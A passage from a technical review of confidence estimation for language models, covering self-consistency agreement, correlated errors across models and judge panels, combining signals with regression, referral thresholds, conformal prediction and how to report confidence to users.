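| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and any two models share exactly one error. The correlation between every pair is 0, so the formula counts three full votes. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second. All three models agree on a wrong answer only in the first case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

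### Ding's audit

The largest direct test of agreement as a confidence score is Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). In it, 53 students in a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls "runners", put each question to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options, and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without instructions to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1.

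Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. It was positive in all 12 combinations of set-up and question set, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was 0.38 or less on the science questions and mostly above 0.45 in mathematics, where wrong answers can differ far more. The table shows how often at least 80% of the calls agreed on a science question, and how often the answer they shared was wrong.

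| Set-up | At least 80% agreement | Wrong when that many agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (three groups of students) | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science entries, and high agreement lowered the risk of error by only about four percentage points. Sampling error was not the main cause. On 28% of the science questions put to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a confident wrong answer.

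Ding calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, but it dates from April 2025 and stronger models have long since replaced it. The students also tested it only without step-by-step reasoning. With mini, this reasoning lowered the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%, so GPT-4.1's 48% error rate probably overstates the problem for a model that reasons before answering. The students hadn't recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right 48% of the time.

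### Answer order and other signals

A model can also agree with itself because it favours certain option letters. Ding tested this by asking mini and GPT-4.1 48 science questions with the answer options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, again with 50 calls each. Mini's most frequent choice had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models picked D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions.

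Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A bias against D does not explain the drop, because the right answers were also spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. With only 48 questions, much of the drop could be chance, and a mistake in tracking the right answer through the shuffles would also lower the measured accuracy, so the unstable choices are better evidence than the drop. A system that uses agreement on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between calls and compare the content of the answers.

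Other signals did no better on these questions. Ding compared agreement with two of them on 50 science questions answered by mini.

| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over ten calls | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| The three combined by average rank | 0.30 | 0.13 |

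The differences between the correlations could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50 science questions and 3 of the 50 mathematics questions.

Ding acknowledges several limits. The main study covers one company's models and two kinds of question, and leaves out models trained to reason. The students wrote their own prompts. Some of the science questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which would make agreement look worse than it is.

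### A stable preference for the wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree so strongly. They used some runs to estimate how often GPT-4.1 models gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers in science and 59% to 78% in mathematics. A tendency to give one wrong answer more often than others is therefore enough to explain most of this agreement.

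They then tested five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. For these models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement on both question sets. However, four of the five got at most 5.4% of the mathematics answers right, so they were probably answering without the long reasoning such models can do. Reasoning could change the result in either direction, because it removes many errors but, as Althoubi found, makes the remaining ones more alike.

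When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more calls makes the result less likely to be right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time. A majority of three calls is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for small models on hard science problems. It also reports that agreement among a few calls could not identify the questions on which voting would help.

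### Different models, same mistakes

Ding ran a small test of whether asking a different model helps, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 48 of the science questions, with ten calls each. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Opus's calls gave the same answer, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When Sonnet's calls agreed that much, 20% of the answers were wrong.

Ding then looked at questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. Haiku chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions, Sonnet on 10 of 14 and Opus on 6 of 12. The models' preferences for certain letters would produce a match on only 27% to 38% of these questions, though for Opus the excess over that rate could be chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong, including one where they all chose D and the answer key lists B. Such cases could be shared mistakes or errors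 in the key.

Larger studies found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second collection of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

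Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. They compared the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, based on the probabilities two models give each option, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

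Among 130 open models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

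### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

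Kohli counted whatever most of 100 people chose as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar data and got only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also showed that the count depends on what is compared. When they compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people, the same 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.75 human answers.

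Three other studies show how much changing the model helps. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured correlations on reasoning problems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured them for rough numerical estimates, and *SynthAVE* (2026) for models checking product data.

| Study | Same model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
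| Ning Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 | – | 0.59 (any two models) |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |

By Ning Liu's figures, ten calls to one model would be worth 1.4 votes, and ten models from different families would be worth 1.9. Changing the model helps more than repeating the call, but models from different companies can still be similar. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60.

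Of the studies in this group, Chen's has the most current models. It tested 67, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The formula predicted only 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models, so it would have made the panel look safer than it was. Some of the 17 problems may have a wrong answer key, and models that all fail don't necessarily give the same answer. But if every model gets a question wrong, no vote among them can get it right. When graduate science questions were asked without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Listing the options can hide these shared failures, because only one model has to guess correctly.

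### When a second model adds evidence

A second model's agreement is informative if that model would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, and when it is right, the second gives the same answer 80% of the time. The table shows how the chance that the first answer is right when the two agree depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes.

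| Mistakes the second model repeats | Chance of being right if they agree | Chance of being right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the second model agrees equally often whether the first is right or wrong, so its answer gives no information about whether the first is right. A developer can estimate these rates from a few hundred questions with known answers.

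The second model's own accuracy matters too, sometimes more than its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation of these errors, the rate of shared acceptance is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

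If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to about 17% instead would have the same effect. In tests of 15 open models with probes that read their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

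Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in their written answers, depending on the test. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

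A second model is most useful when a question has many possible wrong answers. In Ning Liu's test, four models from different families all agreed on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics set, and were right on 99.5% of those. Their unanimous answers to the science questions were right only 77% of the time. That figure may be too low, because the models scored suspiciously badly outside mathematics. The panel got 46% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while Chen measured 85% on a smaller sample of it for one of the panel's members, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

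In a RAG system, a second model that reads the same passages can repeat the same false statement, no matter how differently it was trained. Letting it search a separate collection of documents tests the source as well as the model.

### Ranking answers and saving calls

Agreement can still be useful for ranking answers when it is badly calibrated, and it usually is. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. Even in Kohli's highly correlated panel, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for all others. Disagreement is also firmer evidence than agreement, because when a question has one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

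Agreement can also help decide whether to make more calls. Ding simulated a system that stops making calls once the answers have clearly converged. It used an average of 19.8 calls instead of 50, without making more errors. Ning Liu began with two models and called two more only when they disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as calling all four models every time, but used an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

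However, the extra computation helps only if it goes to a more accurate model. Ding also simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. The system got at most 36% right, while GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%, because the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on those questions.

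## Combining the signals into a decision

A system may have several of these signals for a single answer, but it must either give the answer or refer the question to a person or a stronger model. To choose well, it needs one estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and a threshold that reflects the consequences of errors and referrals.

### Counting evidence once

A signal's *likelihood ratio* (LR) is how many times as often it appears with right answers as with wrong ones. An answer's odds are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Two independent signals multiply the odds:

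$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times \mathrm{LR}_1\times \mathrm{LR}_2$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 630 of 1,000 questions right (63%). All ten calls agree on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 2. A second signal appears with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. The odds that an answer is right start at 630/370 = 1.7. For an answer with both signals, multiplying by 2 and then by 1.5 gives odds of 5.1, or an 84% chance of being right. The table shows when that figure is correct.

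| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 630 | 370 | 63% |
| First signal present | 504 | 148 | 77% |
| Both present, signals independent | 454 | 89 | 84% |
| Both present, second repeats the first | 504 | 148 | 77% |

A wide gap between retrieval scores might be an independent second signal, provided that the gap is equally common whether or not the calls agree, both among right answers and among wrong ones. The test "at least eight of the ten calls agree" would only repeat the first signal, because every unanimous answer also passes it. Its ratio is still 1.5 when measured alone, so a developer who multiplied the two ratios would claim 84% confidence in answers that are right 77% of the time.

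Most signals partly overlap. Repeated and paraphrased calls come from the same model, and the top retrieval score and the gap below it come from the same list. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found an extreme case, in which the part of a model's stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain predicted correctness at close to chance, though it still predicted whether the model would later abstain. A developer who has token probabilities may therefore gain little by adding stated confidence.

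### Fitting the score

*Logistic regression* deals with overlap by choosing all the weights together. It estimates the chance that an answer is right from its signals $s_1,\dots,s_m$:

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j s_j,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum $z$ is the logarithm of the odds, so adding terms is equivalent to multiplying ratios. If one signal repeats another, the fitted weights split the evidence between the two signals instead of counting it twice.

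The fitting requires graded answers, ideally to a random sample of questions from the system's own users. The sample should include questions the system would refer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it refers too many. A missing signal should be recorded as its own yes-or-no feature, since a model that fails to state a confidence may be more likely to be wrong.

The number of errors in a sample limits how many weights it can support. A sample of 500 answers with 90% accuracy contains only 50 errors, which is very few for estimating 20 weights. *VERDI* (2026), which estimates confidence in the verdicts of models that check other texts, uses only seven features for this reason. It also penalizes large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

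Weights from another project are a poor substitute for weights chosen for your own. *Circe* (2026), a method that combines several signals from a model's evaluation of its own answers, uses a fifth of the questions to choose separate weights for each subject area, because the signals' relative reliability varies between areas.

A regression that looks accurate on the answers used to fit it can be overconfident on new ones. The developer therefore keeps back a second group of graded answers and fits a correction, usually the Platt curve:

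$$P_{\text{corrected}}=\sigma(a+b\,z)$$

The number $a$ moves all the estimates up or down, and setting $b$ below 1 makes them less extreme. With $a=0$ and $b=0.7$, for example, an estimate of 95% becomes 89%. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data. A third group, used in neither fit, shows how well the finished score works. All versions of the same question belong in the same group, or the test will partly measure memory of questions used in fitting.

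### A threshold from two costs

Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $C_r$ the cost of a referral and $p$ the chance that the answer is right. Answering costs $(1-p)C_w$ on average, so the system should answer when

$$(1-p)\,C_w<C_r,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>1-\frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

If a wrong answer costs €50 to put right and a referral costs €10, the threshold for answering is an 80% chance of being correct. In the invented example, an answer with two independent signals has an expected error cost of €8.20, so the system should give it. If the second signal only repeats the first, the expected cost is €11.35 and a referral is cheaper, but a system that counted the same evidence twice would still give the answer.

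This rule assumes that referrals always produce the right answer. If the person who receives them is wrong with probability $e$, a referral costs $C_r+eC_w$ on average. When $e$ is 5%, the threshold drops to 75%, and the system should answer in both cases.

The rule also needs calibrated estimates. A developer who has only a ranking can instead try every threshold on the graded answers, add up the losses from errors and referrals at each threshold, and keep the one with the lowest total.

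The questions with the lowest confidence may not be the best ones to refer to a stronger model. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by how many models failed them and compares GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models.

| Questions | Smaller models | GPT-5.4 | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
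| Hard | 23% | 69% | 46 points |
| Easy | 61% | 92% | 31 points |
| Easiest | 100% | 94% | −6 points |

Referral helped most on the second-hardest group, because the stronger model often failed on the hardest one too. The groups contain only 33 to 95 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain. Bao and colleagues then tried sending a question to GPT-5.5 only when agreement across seven reworded versions fell between two thresholds, which they set using just 30 questions per dataset. On 280 test questions, this rule beat the best alternative by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points, and the smallest of these gains is less than one question. In three of the four comparisons, the best alternative was choosing questions at random, so the other signals did no better than chance. Using similar signals to choose between ways of reasoning within one model did not improve accuracy.

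### Stated confidence plus agreement

The most promising combination is the equally weighted average of stated confidence and agreement that Del and colleagues tested. It takes only two calls. The table shows its average AUROC beside that of stated confidence alone.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 call | Stated, 2 calls | Combined, 2 calls | Combined, 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
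| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The reported gains of 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 points elsewhere compare two calls with one. When both sides use two calls, the gains are 10.8 points in mathematics and about 4.5 elsewhere, which is still a lot for a method with no training. The exact weights given to the two signals hardly mattered, as long as neither was zero.

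Combining stated confidence with agreement probably works well because each signal separates answers that the other scores the same. Two calls either agree or disagree, so agreement alone gives only two possible scores, and stated confidence can rank the answers that share a score. As the number of calls rises, the two signals become more correlated and the benefit of further calls shrinks. The combination with two calls does worse than the better single signal with eight calls on three of the 17 tasks, including law.

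Two calls give most of the gain that Del and colleagues measured and take much less compute than the ten samples Ghosh and colleagues used.

### Hybrids against simpler methods

A larger comparison is less favourable to complicated formulas. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* covers 24 methods that need only a model's text. On three sets of open questions and four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, three hybrids had these average results:

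| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best agreement method | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, 1 call | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, 5 calls | 0.825 | 0.086 |

BSDetector gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's verdict on its own answer a weight of 0.3. It was slightly worse at ranking answers than the best method based on agreement alone.

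DiNCo takes the average of the agreement between calls and a corrected version of the model's stated confidence. The correction divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and the alternatives. If a model states 90% confidence in 1932 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence in 1935, the corrected confidence in 1932 is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

SteerConf prompts the model to be cautious in some calls and confident in others. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of stability, one for the confidence and one for the answer. Its AUROC was the highest, but only 0.001 above that of a simpler method, which prompts the model for several candidate answers with probabilities and averages the results of five calls. The simpler method was much better calibrated.

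On one set of questions about supplied conversations, GPT-5-mini got 96% right with SteerConf, but its ECE was 0.44. The instruction to be cautious probably lowered its stated confidence too much. Recalibration on held-out answers could fix much of that error, but without it, a system using the score would have referred a great many correct answers.

A combination can also improve one measure and worsen another. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), a hybrid score had the highest AUROC, but agreement alone had the lowest ECE (0.029, against 0.044 for the hybrid). Ding's average of three ranked signals was better calibrated than agreement but no better at ranking. Veselý and colleagues caught more unanswerable questions at the Czech nuclear regulator when they added a language model's rating to retrieval features, perhaps because only the rating came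 from reading the pages.

### AB-RAG's combined score

AB-RAG, the system that Kamthan built to decide when to retrieve more text, shows what can go wrong with weights set by hand. Its final score is

$$\mathrm{Conf}=0.7\,S_1+0.05\,S_2+0.25\,S_3$$

where $S_1$ is the model's certainty, $S_2$ the similarity between answer and text, and $S_3$ the variance of the rescaled reranker scores. Kamthan chose the weights after measuring the signals on the same questions. Even so, the combined score had a lower AUROC than certainty alone in all four tests.

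| Model and questions | Certainty alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.733 |

Two weak signals diluted a useful one, and one of the weak signals correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction for Claude. A regression fitted to graded answers could have given the weak signals weights near zero, or a negative weight where the data supported it.

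The formula also gives the two extra signals less influence than the weights suggest. For Llama and Claude, certainty is the agreement among three samples, so it can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. If two of three samples agree, the score is therefore at most 0.467 + 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.58, which is below the system's threshold of 0.6. If all three agree, the score is at least 0.7. For these two models, the decision to stop or retrieve more should depend only on whether all three samples agreed.

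One published example for Claude has a score of 0.41, which the final formula cannot produce from three samples, so some results may come from an earlier version. Splitting answers by confidence is still useful. On TriviaQA, 57.6% of Claude's 139 answers above the threshold matched the answer key exactly, and none of the 61 below it did.

### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options instead of one answer, and the set is larger when the model is less sure. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the set contains the right option with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the developer chooses $\alpha$. The guarantee requires only that the calibration questions and the new questions are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information,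 as if they had been shuffled together.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version for longer text. It splits an answer into claims, scores each claim and deletes those that don't score above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes $n$ calibration questions and finds, for each one, the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. The developer then sorts these $n$ values from low to high and uses the one in position

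$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 questions and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 18th value. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, and if it is exchangeable with the others, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls in one of the first 18 places with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the filter removes every false claim. The argument works for any scoring method, even a bad one. A bad score just forces the filter to delete more.

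That is also the main weakness, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success. If the filter empties half of all answers, a 90% guarantee allows false claims in up to 20% of the answers that users see. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, requiring high factual accuracy produced many empty or uninformative answers.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. A system could avoid false claims on 98% of the easy questions but only 58% of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall if four in five questions are easy. No method can give an exact guarantee for every kind of question without further assumptions about the data.

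### When new questions differ

To test the condition, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 examples of claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on text from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration questions restored accuracy to the guaranteed level, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

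The false claims were unusually hard to catch because the researchers kept only those that a model accepted as something it might have written itself. But the tests were easy in another way, because the researchers gave the model reference text chosen to be enough to answer the question, and a real search often returns less.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) deals with changes in how a system produces its scores, which a new model version or a different temperature could cause. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack that changes a model's scores without changing the question, by exploiting models' tendency to go along with other people's opinions. A common correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but it cannot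 help here because the questions are identical.

Ordinary recalibration also depends on test conditions matching those in use, although it has no formal guarantee. Developers should repeat either procedure after any change to the system and keep grading a random sample of new answers in case users' questions change.

### Long answers

A single score says little about an answer with many claims. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the whole answer is free of errors 60% of the time. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 50% to 95%:

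$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)\;\le\;P(\text{all true})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

A score for each claim lets the reader see which of the ten to check. It also lets a system apply the cost rule to each claim separately, so a drug dose needs a higher score than a date in the background section.

Scoring every claim can take little computation. For biographies, Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with a small fraction of the computation. When they used a language model, numerical scores worked better than true-or-false judgments, and averaging several scores worked better than using one.

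Deleting doubtful claims can leave text that no longer answers the question, so a test should also measure how often the remaining text is sufficient. Claim scores cannot reveal important omissions, such as a missing side effect, because there is no claim to score.

### Tasks with many steps

The tests of combined scores in this section all concern questions, and their results may not carry over to *agents*, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Multiplying the scores of an agent's individual steps gives a poor estimate of its chance of completing the task. For 20 independent steps with a 98% success rate each, this method gives a 67% chance of success. The true chance may be higher because an agent can notice and repair errors, or lower because it can misread the task at the start and carry out every step correctly for the wrong goal. It is better to fit a score to finished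 tasks that people have graded, using signals recorded at fixed points along the way.

The cost rule should still govern individual actions, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose asking the user counts as 1 unit of harm. If a bad draft counts as 2, the agent should write it without asking when its chance of being right is above 50%. If wrongly deleting a customer's records counts as 500, the threshold is 99.8%. Testing a score at that level takes a very large sample. Even after 1,500 deletions without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2%. For actions that could do serious harm and can't be undone, a developer will seldom have enough evidence to let a confidence score replace a person's approval.

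### What to tell the user

A reader who sees only a percentage may assume that somebody has checked it. An honest report of confidence includes the evidence behind the number, as in this invented example.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Signals | Agreement among five calls, and the gap between retrieval scores |
| Test | 1,200 questions from staff in October, graded by two specialists, with the current model and documents |
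| Result at this level | 168 of 200 answers were right (84%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 88%) |
| Coverage | The system answers 70% of questions and refers the rest |

The result should come from answers with similar scores, because the system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. The interval matters because small tests are imprecise. If the same 84% came from 21 correct answers out of 25, the interval would run from about 65% to 94%. Most users need only the result and a link to the rest, but a developer or auditor needs all of it. For a long answer, the report should also make clear whether the figure applies to each claim or to the whole text.

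If nobody has tested the score on comparable questions, the report should include a direct description of the evidence and the label "not calibrated", as in "Nine of ten calls gave this answer; not calibrated." Writing "90% confidence" would present the model's consistency as the probability that its answer is correct.
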